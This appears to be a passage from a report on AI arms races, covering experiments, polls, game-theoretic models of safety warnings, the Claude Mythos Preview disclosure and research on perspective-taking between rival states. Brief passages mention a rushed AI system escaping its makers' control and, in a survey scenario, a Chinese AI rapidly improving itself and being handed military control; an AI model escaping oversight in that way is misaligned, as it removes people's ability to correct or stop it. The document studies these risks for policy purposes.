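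Experiments on conspiracy theories give a partial reply to Kahan, because many psychologists had thought that people believed these theories for reasons that evidence could not address. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 2,193 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. An AI system then argued with most of them. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the standard version, by 11.6 when the AI was told only to inform, and by just 3.8 when it was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning. In the second, one tailored message lowered belief nearly as much as a whole conversation (11.8 points against 14.6), while a chat about an unrelated topic lowered it by only 1.4.

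Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most often shared the theory, the conversation still lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat did, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Kahan's objection. But most people changed their minds only partly. In the first experiment's standard version, about one in six of those who had leaned towards the theory ended up leaning against it. Costello and colleagues also took their measurements straight after the conversation. And belief in conspiracy theories is probably easier to change than views on AI risk, since many conspiracy theories contradict well-established facts, whereas people who know the facts about AI very well still disagree about how dangerous it will become.

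The AI argued against the reasons each person had given. An official in a technology race may well justify racing by saying that the rival will build the technology anyway, and no fact about how dangerous it is would rebut that.

### Players who knew the risk

In the earlier worked game, learning that the danger is above 40 percent turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is the closest thing to a laboratory test of whether people respond to danger in this way. Its participants, paired online, each played a company racing for "technological supremacy".

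In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two Safe players got 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

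A player who won or tied could still lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The instructions explained this rule, and players had to pass a comprehension test before playing.

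These are the average earnings that the rules imply for players who never change their minds:

| One player's average earnings | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. At 60 percent they earn less than half as much as the careful pair, and at 90 percent about a ninth as much. Yet in the main sample of 338 participants, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum was 10 percent and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent.

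Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and they had a theoretical reason to expect a difference. Of the four simple strategies they compared, the only stable one at 90 percent is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move, whereas at 60 percent opening with Unsafe does better. With about 240 players in the two groups, a small effect could have gone undetected, but there was no sign of one. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing these results, so the difference between 64 and 56 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. Players' general appetite for risk, measured by their choice among six lotteries, also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

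The rules may explain part of this. If a rival always chooses Safe, a player can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe in just one round. In a nine-round race, that choice carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything, even in the most dangerous version. If the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player earns slightly more by doing the same (6.8) than by always choosing Safe (5.4).

Players seem to have paid more attention to each other. In one of the simpler analyses, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was clear only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and even then it was barely statistically significant.

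These findings about the state of the race are exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their original predictions failed, and the effect of the rival's last move is weaker in the type of model they had planned to use (p = 0.057). The rival's moves also depend on what has already happened in the race, so they may not have caused what came next.

The first of two larger obstacles to drawing lessons for education is that the risk was private. A player who chose Unsafe endangered only their own winnings, while a company or state that rushes AI endangers its rival as well. In one way this makes the result more discouraging, because players had an unusually good selfish reason to be careful. They could remove their own risk completely by choosing Safe, which a state can't do while its rival races. But a private risk also leaves out the desire not to destroy everyone else,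 which might matter a great deal in reality.

The other obstacle is that each player saw only one figure for the risk, so the experiment didn't show how players react to new information about it. A government that has believed for years that the risk is 60 percent and then learns that it is 90 percent might react quite differently from a player who reads "90%" on a screen with £2 at stake.

### People who worry more about AI

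Fear of AI does not seem to make people want to hold back. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, found that people who worried more about AI were keener on giving it to armies, the opposite of the researchers' prediction. They surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries.

Respondents judged six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated how much AI threatens jobs, people's control over their own lives, fair politics and the existence of humanity. Each extra point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI. This association was small compared with those for perceived benefits (0.45) and hawkish views about military force (0.17).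 But it was positive even for the autonomous defence system, which was the least popular use in every country.

The result is a correlation. Jungherr and colleagues questioned each person once and didn't try to change anyone's level of worry, so it doesn't tell us what a warning would do. Several things could produce it:

- Some people may think AI is dangerous, expect other states to build it, and conclude that their own army had better have it too. This is the security dilemma at work in public opinion, and if it is the main explanation, warnings could increase support for racing.
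- Other people may simply think AI is a big deal. They would then give high scores both to its dangers and to its military usefulness, without either belief causing the other.
- Some people choose high numbers on any scale that a pollster puts in front of them.
- The analysis compares people who object equally strongly to machines making life-and-death decisions. If worry about AI leads people to that objection, the comparison leaves out one of the main ways in which worry could reduce support.

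Jungherr and colleagues suggest the first two but say that their data cannot separate them. Most of their questions about risk also had nothing to do with racing. Someone can fear that AI will take their job without knowing that a rushed AI system might escape its makers' control.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) raises a similar puzzle. Of the 2,000 Americans surveyed, those who said they were more familiar with AI thought it more important for the United States to lead, even after allowing for age, sex and education. Teaching people about AI in general could make them more eager to win. Alternatively, people who are excited about AI may both read more about it and want their country to have the best AI.

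### Giving people a warning and seeing what happens

Researchers can get past these puzzles by giving warnings to randomly chosen people. An early attempt was by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All their American respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- a nationalist one, in which a senior National Security Council official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China
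- a warning, with a quotation from Elon Musk, that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- the same warning with an appeal to common humanity, in which Stephen Hawking spoke of using AI for the good of all people

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages.

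Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 percent. No article clearly raised support for cooperation. The Hawking article gave the same warning about war but had no clear effect, perhaps because the appeal to humanity distracted people from the danger or because Musk was more persuasive than Hawking. The Musk result could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and even if no article had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

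If the effect is real, it suggests that people can become less supportive of an arms race without becoming more supportive of cooperation. Most respondents did not see the two policies as opposites. Agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (a correlation of −0.05), and on average people weakly supported both. Those who had read the Musk article were more likely to think they had to choose between them. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that a message has to explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely. The experiment is also several years old, and its respondents had seen far less of what AI can do than people have now.

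In a more recent pilot, 42 members of an online chat group, who were better informed about AI than most people, estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years. About half of them first had to imagine being the American president in a crisis. In the scenario, advisers report that a Chinese AI has begun rapidly improving itself and that China will soon give it control of the country's military. The security team unanimously recommends an immediate strike, and the president must decide whether to authorise it.

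| Forecast for the next 100 years | Without the scenario | With the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI labs and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| Robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved to a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four forecasts were higher among those who had read the scenario, and a combined test gave p = 0.04. With so few people, a handful of unusual answers could have produced the difference. Higher forecasts also don't show that readers became more willing to make concessions themselves. They may have concluded that a terrifying near miss would force the two governments to cooperate. Although those who read the scenario rated cooperation as more likely, 38 percent of them ordered the hypothetical strike, which would start a war. This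 is a good reason to measure what people would do as well as what they expect.

### Safety or staying ahead of China

Voters don't set the pace of AI development, and leaders may respond differently to the same facts. But politicians often defend racing by saying the public wants to beat China, and by 2026 there were plenty of polls to check that claim against.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64 percent of American adults think AI is developing too fast and 8 percent think it is developing too slowly. In the same poll, many more people gave high priority to keeping AI under human control than to competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). However, people rated each goal separately, so they could have called both essential.

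Other pollsters made people choose between caution and speed. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research poll that asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might make the United States lose its lead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked people to choose between careful and fast development.

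| Poll | Question | Safety or caution | Speed or leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | How important is each goal? | About 8 in 10 (human control) | Slightly under half (competing with China) |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it that the US leads in AI? | – | 43% extremely or very important |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead? | A majority | A minority |
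| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |

Caution comes out ahead wherever people were offered both options. But the Fox News question didn't mention that caution might have drawbacks, and much of the support for safety in other polls came from similar questions, such as the AI Policy Institute's, in which 86 percent agreed that they wanted an off switch. The Change Research question is more informative because it named a drawback. However, an earlier Change Research poll had found majorities in favour of keeping America's lead and slowing China down, so voters who choose safety over the lead still want to keep it.

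The way pollsters group the answers can make the same public look relaxed or hawkish. RAND reported that 72 percent of Americans thought US leadership in AI was important, while Pew Research Center reported 43 percent a year later. Opinion may have shifted a little, but RAND counted all scores of 6 or more out of 10, and Pew's 43 percent covers only the top two answers. Adding the 34 percent who told Pew that leadership was "somewhat" important gives 77 percent.

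Support for a policy depends even more on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21 percent chose the ban. A campaigner could truthfully quote either number. Support for a ban on local data centres similarly fell from 57 to 38 percent when the other option included safety rules.

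Reminding people of China also changes their answers. In an older poll, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same people about AI policy before and after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as fast as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, while 50 percent still preferred limits. If a short reminder of a rival can shift opinion this much, the effect of a short lesson about danger may not last through an election campaign.

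Sponsors choose a poll's questions, so it helps to know who paid for it. The AI Policy Institute calls its research independent, but TIME describes it as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers whose jobs AI threatens. A sponsor's interest doesn't make a result wrong. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group set up to strengthen American competitiveness in technology, and found that 80 percent of adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while only 9 percent preferred speed. But that question did not mention China.

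Differences in wording also make it hard to say how fast concern is growing. In a 2023 poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Concern has very probably risen, but some of the 30-point difference may come from the wording, because "a potential threat to survival" is easier to agree with than "extinction".

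None of these questions shows whether voters see a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because none specifies what China would do in return. A pollster could find out by asking voters the adviser's first two questions: should the United States slow down if inspectors confirm that China has done so, and should it slow down if China keeps racing? People who said yes only to the first would need assurance that China was slowing down more than another warning about the danger.

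## Deciding what to disclose when a warning can speed up a rival

Anyone who hears that a technology is dangerous also learns that it is powerful, and usually that somebody thinks it will arrive soon. A voter may then want limits on it, while a rival laboratory or government may try to build it faster.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk that comes from spreading true information. A warning can create such a risk without giving away any technical detail. Merely knowing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes a state more likely to succeed in building one. Even repeating public facts can do harm, because it shows a rival with a hundred possible projects which one its competitors take seriously. A warning can also reveal its source's capabilities, as when a laboratory reports that its AI has broken into computers.

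Keeping quiet isn't always safe either. As Bostrom points out, an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb.

### A laboratory, a rival and a proven hazard

Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models the choice facing an AI laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability. The laboratory can publish the proof as a warning, which lets defenders fix vulnerable software, or stay silent. A rival doesn't know whether the laboratory is advanced, with a lead that the rival could still overcome. It sees only whether the laboratory publishes a warning, and then either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates.

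The warning proves only that the hazard exists, but advanced laboratories run into hazards more often, so the rival treats it as a clue about the sender's progress and has a reason to speed up. The rival also learns that rushing is riskier than it had thought, which is a reason to slow down.

Suppose accelerating is worth 10 to the rival if the laboratory is advanced and 2 if it isn't. Accelerating also has drawbacks that subtract 4, and a proven hazard subtracts another 2. The rival therefore has a net gain of 4 against an advanced laboratory and a net loss of 4 against any other, so it accelerates only if it thinks the chance of facing an advanced one is at least 0.5. Suppose also that 60 percent of hazard findings come from advanced laboratories. If every laboratory had to publish, the rival would accelerate after every warning, for an average gain of 0.8.

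However, laboratories that can choose will not all publish. The rival's acceleration lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3, because it has a lead to lose, and any other laboratory's by 1. Publishing raises either laboratory's payoff by 2, before subtracting the effort of preparing the report, which varies from case to case. If the rival always accelerated, no advanced laboratory would publish. The rival would then know that every warning came from a laboratory with no real lead, and would have no reason to accelerate. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would publish equally often, and accelerating would be worthwhile again because of the 60 percent figure.

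The balance lies at 2/7. When the rival accelerates after two warnings in seven, an advanced laboratory publishes if its report costs less than 2 − 3 × 2/7 = 8/7, and any other laboratory publishes if its report costs less than 2 − 1 × 2/7 = 12/7. If costs are spread evenly, advanced laboratories publish two-thirds as often as the others. Exactly half of all warnings then come from them, which leaves the rival indifferent. (No rival has to roll dice. Ding finds a similar pattern when rivals differ in what acceleration costs them.)

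If the hazard were more frightening, so that proof of it added 3 to the rival's losses instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 62.5 percent. That is above the 60 percent of findings that come from advanced laboratories, so no warning would set off acceleration. This result depends on the rival fearing its own haste, and a warning that makes only the other laboratory's AI look dangerous may not create that fear.

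### When voluntary warnings lower the risk

A warning can make everyone safer even if it speeds up a rival. Suppose a laboratory's only benefit from publishing a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would harm it too. Producing the report costs money, and publishing it may shrink the laboratory's lead, so it will publish only if it expects defenders' fixes to remove more risk than the rival's haste adds. Ding proves that, under these conditions, voluntary warnings lower the overall risk of an accident.

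Rewards for publishing, whether subsidies, praise or new customers, can undo this. The table below adds Ding's accident figures to the worked example: a warning's fixes cut the risk by 3 percentage points, the rival's acceleration adds 4, and the laboratory would lose 25 in an accident. It would lose between 0 and 10 by reporting.

| Reward for publishing | Hazard findings published | Warnings that set off acceleration | Average change in accident risk per hazard finding |
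|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 11% | −0.13 points |
| 1.25 (the case above) | 14% | 29% | −0.25 points |
| 3.25 | 27% | 57% | −0.20 points |
| 5.25 | 41% | 86% | +0.18 points |

A modest reward helps because the laboratory ignores the harm an accident would do to others, so it publishes too little. The best reward is about 1.9. If the reward exceeds 4.5, the world would be safer with no warnings at all. An official who only counted warnings and checked their accuracy would miss this change, because in every row the warnings are true and half of them come from advanced laboratories.

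The proof that unrewarded warnings are safe covers only an accident that would harm the laboratory itself, and it assumes that the laboratory judges its rival's reaction correctly. A company could still publish a warning to protect its own customers while the resulting race endangered other people. AI companies are also unlikely to publish without any reward, since a reputation for both safety and power is good for business. In 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made roughly this complaint about a rival's warning, calling it "fear-based marketing".

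### What rivals learn about each other's strength

Ding's rival speeds up because it thinks it can still catch up. If the lead were too large to close, news of progress would discourage it instead. So the effect of a warning depends partly on what competitors already know about each other.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) compared three states of knowledge in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its precaution. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its precaution. At μ = 2, having the greatest possible capability adds twice as much to a team's score as abandoning all precaution. Enmity between teams is 1 if a team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, and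 0.5 if it considers a rival's win half as good as its own.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, μ = 1 | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In each column, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate, while a team that doesn't know its position has less reason to take risks. It is less clear whether teams that know their own capability should also learn their rivals'. If they know only their own, the winner takes large risks only when both teams are weak. If they know everyone's, the leader takes large risks when its rival is close behind, even if both are strong.

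*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model, so the stronger side usually wins but not always. In this version, revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. It reduces competition between rivals who learn they are far apart, because cutting corners on safety would hardly change who wins, but increases it between those who learn they are close, because a small sacrifice of safety might decide the race.

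Which effect is larger depends on how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In the main example, openness is safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches 6. At that level, a side that starts even with its rival and gives up a tenth of the maximum precautions raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 percent. Decisiveness probably rises as a technology gets closer and researchers know better what will work, so openness that helps early on could become dangerous near the end.

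Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was behind but close. President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project, and the first American satellite was in orbit within four months.

In the missile race, by contrast, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bragged about a lead that didn't exist. The US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built its own quickly in response. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information from Moscow might have prevented the race. That is plausible for the early years, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it learned how few the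 Soviets had.

### The 1939 letter

The best-known warning about a transformative technology helped to create the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, feared that the Germans would build such a bomb. He and his colleagues drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The letter said that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

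Roosevelt set up a committee with an initial budget of $6,000. The full-scale American programme began only in 1941–42, after British scientists concluded that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. The letter helped to start the programme, but it might well have achieved little without the British work.

Roosevelt learned from the letter that a bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. The physics was right, and Germany did have a uranium project, but it never came close to a bomb. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Manhattan Project put speed ahead of safety partly because Americans were uncertain about German progress. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Einstein as saying that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail.

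Szilard and Einstein had good reason to write, since a German bomb would have been a catastrophe and nobody in America could rule it out. But when better information about Germany came, it did not stop the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who observed that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. By then many people and a great deal of money depended on finishing the bomb. Szilard, who had done much to start the project, later joined the scientists campaigning to control the bomb.

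### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for public safety and national security could be severe. The company did not release the model to the general public. It gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws first.

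For flaws that nobody had yet fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, a kind of digital fingerprint. The hash hid the details from attackers but lets Anthropic prove later that it had them at the time. Anthropic did not try to hide its progress from competitors. In the same announcement, it published the model's test scores and argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

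A week later OpenAI widened its own cybersecurity programme and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes this as the next step in a programme that had begun in February. Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. Releasing a specialised model for defenders also isn't the same as speeding up research. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is a better example of a company reacting to a competitor's progress, though it didn't involve a warning. OpenAI has said that it began a concentrated effort on the problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

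The response in China looks more like acceleration. In June the cybersecurity company 360 presented two tools that it called a domestic answer to Mythos. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, said such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others" (Quartz, 2026). He also called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" (Shen, 2026, *Mutually assured disruption?*). Zhou clearly knew about the warning and used it to justify the tools.

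Still, this isn't enough to show that the warning caused the work. Zhou sells cybersecurity tools and gains from making them sound essential, and 360 might have built them anyway. The Wire reports that the US government had meanwhile ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of a less powerful version of the model, and that the order itself alarmed Beijing. A Chinese official who wanted an equivalent system by June could have been responding to the announcement, to the export order or simply to the model's existence.

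Chinese analysts also had a defensive reason to want a model like Mythos. In ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, analysts at the consulting firm IDC complained that Chinese companies had no place in Project Glasswing. They would have to find and fix the same flaws on their own, while their American counterparts had Mythos. Chinese users did get some of the benefit, because anyone can install a published fix to open-source software. But a rival that learns of a dangerous technology without getting the means to defend against it has an additional reason to build that technology.

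### Warnings and the founding of AI companies

Some critics of the AI safety movement say its early warnings helped inspire the companies now racing to build advanced AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point in a February 2023 social media post. He credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with getting many people interested in human-level AI, helping DeepMind get funding, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, later released in litigation, Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly over safety concerns, and built another leading laboratory.

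So warnings influenced some founders, but it is much harder to say that their companies would not exist without them. Altman was writing about a prominent critic and may have enjoyed the irony. DeepMind's founders were already fascinated by AI, and the technical successes of the early 2010s would have attracted investors anyway. Without the warnings, a similar race might have started a little later, perhaps among people who thought less about safety.

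These founders accepted that AI would be powerful and dangerous, assumed that somebody would build it, and decided that it had better be someone careful. Unlike Ding's rival, they weren't inferring a competitor's secret progress from a report. A warning that doesn't challenge the assumption that somebody will build AI can lead the people it was meant to restrain to build it themselves.

### Public, confidential or delayed

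A laboratory or government deciding whom to warn should first ask who can act on the warning. If a few software maintainers can remove the danger, only they need the details, at least until the fix is ready. If the remedy is a law, or requires millions of people to change what they do, telling only a few experts will achieve little.

A confidential channel can help even if public warnings continue. Suppose a laboratory in the worked example can also report privately to defenders, but a private report reaches fewer of them and so is worth 1.75 to the laboratory instead of 2. In Ding's model, the rival then accelerates after only 1 in 12 public warnings instead of 2 in 7. An advanced laboratory gains an extra 0.25 by going public but loses 3 if the rival accelerates. If the rival accelerated more often than 1 in 12 times, every advanced laboratory would report privately, and the rival would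 gain nothing by accelerating after a public warning. In Ding's own example, the confidential option reduces accident risk more than six times as much as public warnings alone.

This works only if the channel doesn't leak. Fudenberg and Koh's work on pacing implies that rivals find it harder to trust each other to hold back when they can't see each other's capabilities, a drawback of secrecy that the model leaves out. A laboratory might therefore report the hazard privately while letting inspectors confirm how far its research has progressed.

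Delaying a warning makes sense when the danger can be fixed. The laboratory can publish the warning once the fix is in place, when attackers can do less with it and the progress it reveals is less current. But until then users are exposed and can't protect themselves, and someone else may find the same flaw. Setting a deadline in advance helps, because a laboratory with a lead to protect can always find a reason to wait longer.

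A public warning can at least avoid advertising the technology by describing the hazard and the defence and leaving out benchmark scores and talk of winning. It should also give rivals a reason to fear their own systems. If the warning is about what a rival is doing, as in 1939, whoever gives it should say how sure they are and how anyone could find out more.

Confidential reporting is hardest to arrange between hostile states. An American laboratory can tell its own government about a hazard, but a Chinese laboratory about to make the same mistake won't hear about it. If the Chinese government learns that a secret report exists, it may imagine something worse than the hazard described. The two states would need an intermediary they both trusted to pass on the warning without the technical details that could help a rival.

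## Teaching each side how the other sees the situation

Two governments can agree that a race may ruin them both and still race, because neither trusts the other to hold back. In the worked game, when the chance of disaster is 50%, each government must be at least two-thirds sure that the other will hold back before it will do the same. Many writers on war hope that governments can become more confident of this by learning how the other side sees the situation, so that they stop mistaking a rival's precautions for preparations to attack.

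The hope that rivals will compete less if they understand how the other side sees the situation owes a good deal to Cold War psychologists. In 1961 Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American who spoke Russian, described a visit to the Soviet Union. He wrote that the Soviet view of America was distorted and "curiously similar to our view of them". Each side took the other's actions as hostile, and Bronfenbrenner feared that these beliefs could become self-fulfilling. Allison Abbe retells the story in *Perceiving a Competitor* (2026), a monograph for the US Army War College.

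Ralph White, another American psychologist, later argued for "realistic empathy", which means understanding what an opponent thinks and feels without having to agree. White recommended that intelligence agencies use it, and some of its advocates are not doves. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) lists among them Robert McNamara, US defense secretary for much of the Vietnam War, and H. R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term.

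Booth and Wheeler help show what such understanding could achieve by dividing the security dilemma into two problems, interpreting a rival's behaviour and deciding how to respond. One of their examples is missile defence. The George W. Bush administration said its defences would protect America against a limited attack by states such as Iran or North Korea. Critics abroad replied that a shield also helps the side that strikes first, because the United States could destroy most of an enemy's missiles on the ground and rely on the shield to stop the few that remained.

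An American official who understood this would no longer treat a Chinese objection as proof of aggressive plans. But the official would still have to decide whether to limit the shield, abandon it or build it anyway. Booth and Wheeler also accept that no government can fully know another's intentions, especially when both keep secrets and sometimes lie.

Understanding a rival's fear can even give a government more reason to race. Suppose a government in the worked game thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is aggressive, and assumes that a peaceable rival would hold back. It is then 70 percent sure of restraint, which is just enough for it to hold back too. After studying its rival, it learns that the chance of aggression is only 10 percent, but also that a peaceable rival would be frightened enough to race half the time. Its confidence in the rival's restraint falls to 0.9 ×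 0.5, or 45 percent, so it races, even though it now thinks the rival is less likely to be aggressive. To benefit from what it has learned, it would have to calm the rival.

### Imagining a rival's point of view

Perspective-taking means deliberately imagining a situation as another person or state sees it. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) studied its effects in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, using parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. They first looked for the habit of mind behind the security dilemma, in which people see their own country's actions as defensive and fail to realise how those actions look from abroad. They found signs of it in both publics, especially among the Chinese respondents.

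Perspective-taking changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation. According to Landau-Wells's summary, people who saw the same action by the other country could become either more or less willing to escalate, depending on what they already believed about that country. People who habitually consider others' points of view showed much the same pattern as people whom the researchers had asked to do so, which makes it less likely that poor instructions caused the result.

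An American who tries to imagine how a Chinese leader sees a US naval patrol has no new information about Chinese leaders and must rely on existing beliefs. Someone who thinks China wants to drive the United States out of Asia will picture a leader planning to do so, while someone who thinks China feels surrounded will picture a nervous one. Neither has a reason to become more certain, but a vivid picture of an enemy's plans can feel like evidence.

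Epley and two colleagues found something similar in competitive bargaining experiments they ran in 2006. People who took their opponents' perspective overestimated how selfish those opponents would be. Kertzer and colleagues also found that perspective-taking can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are threatened. Seeing one's country as a rival sees it may mean seeing it as a bully, and many people would rather reject that picture than learn from it.

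These experiments measured what members of the public preferred, not what governments did. They also concerned two countries that already distrusted each other. Perspective-taking might work better before rivals come to distrust each other, when they also need it less.

Telling people directly about the security dilemma doesn't seem to work much better, at least in a survey. The reminders that Bell and Quek tried without much success included trade, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. Jervis thought statesmen failed to understand this last point. Bell and Quek ran the experiments twice, more than three years apart, so one unusually bad moment in relations can't explain the result.

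However, a reminder is a weak form of teaching, since everybody in the experiment presumably already knew that both countries had nuclear weapons. Some of the reminders could also have alarmed people. Trade gives two countries a reason to avoid war, but it also makes each depend on goods that the other could cut off. Nuclear weapons deter an attack because each country could destroy the other.

### Who responds

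Perspective-taking looks somewhat more promising when the question is whether to sign a treaty. Don Casler and Dylan Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans whether the United States should ratify a hypothetical agreement on climate change or nuclear weapons. They asked some respondents, chosen at random, to first consider the agreement from the point of view of the leader of China or India. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, reports that this barely raised support on average but raised it considerably among independents and moderate Republicans.

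Casler and Groves had predicted this. Democrats already tend to favour international cooperation, which leaves less room to move them, and strong partisans of either party hold firmer views. Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and Joe Biden, all Democrats, have praised the practice of seeing the world through a rival's eyes, so it may have the least effect on the opinions of its strongest supporters.

People who described themselves as more empathetic were also considerably more supportive of treaties, but this correlation is weak evidence about the effects of teaching. Empathetic people may differ from others in many ways, and a survey prompt doesn't turn a less empathetic person into a more empathetic one.

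Further tests suggested that the prompt worked mainly by making people feel warmer towards the other country rather than by improving their strategic reasoning. Warmth may be enough to win a vote on a climate treaty, but it is less reliable in an arms race, where a single hostile act could reverse it and a government needs to predict what its rival will do, whether or not it likes them.

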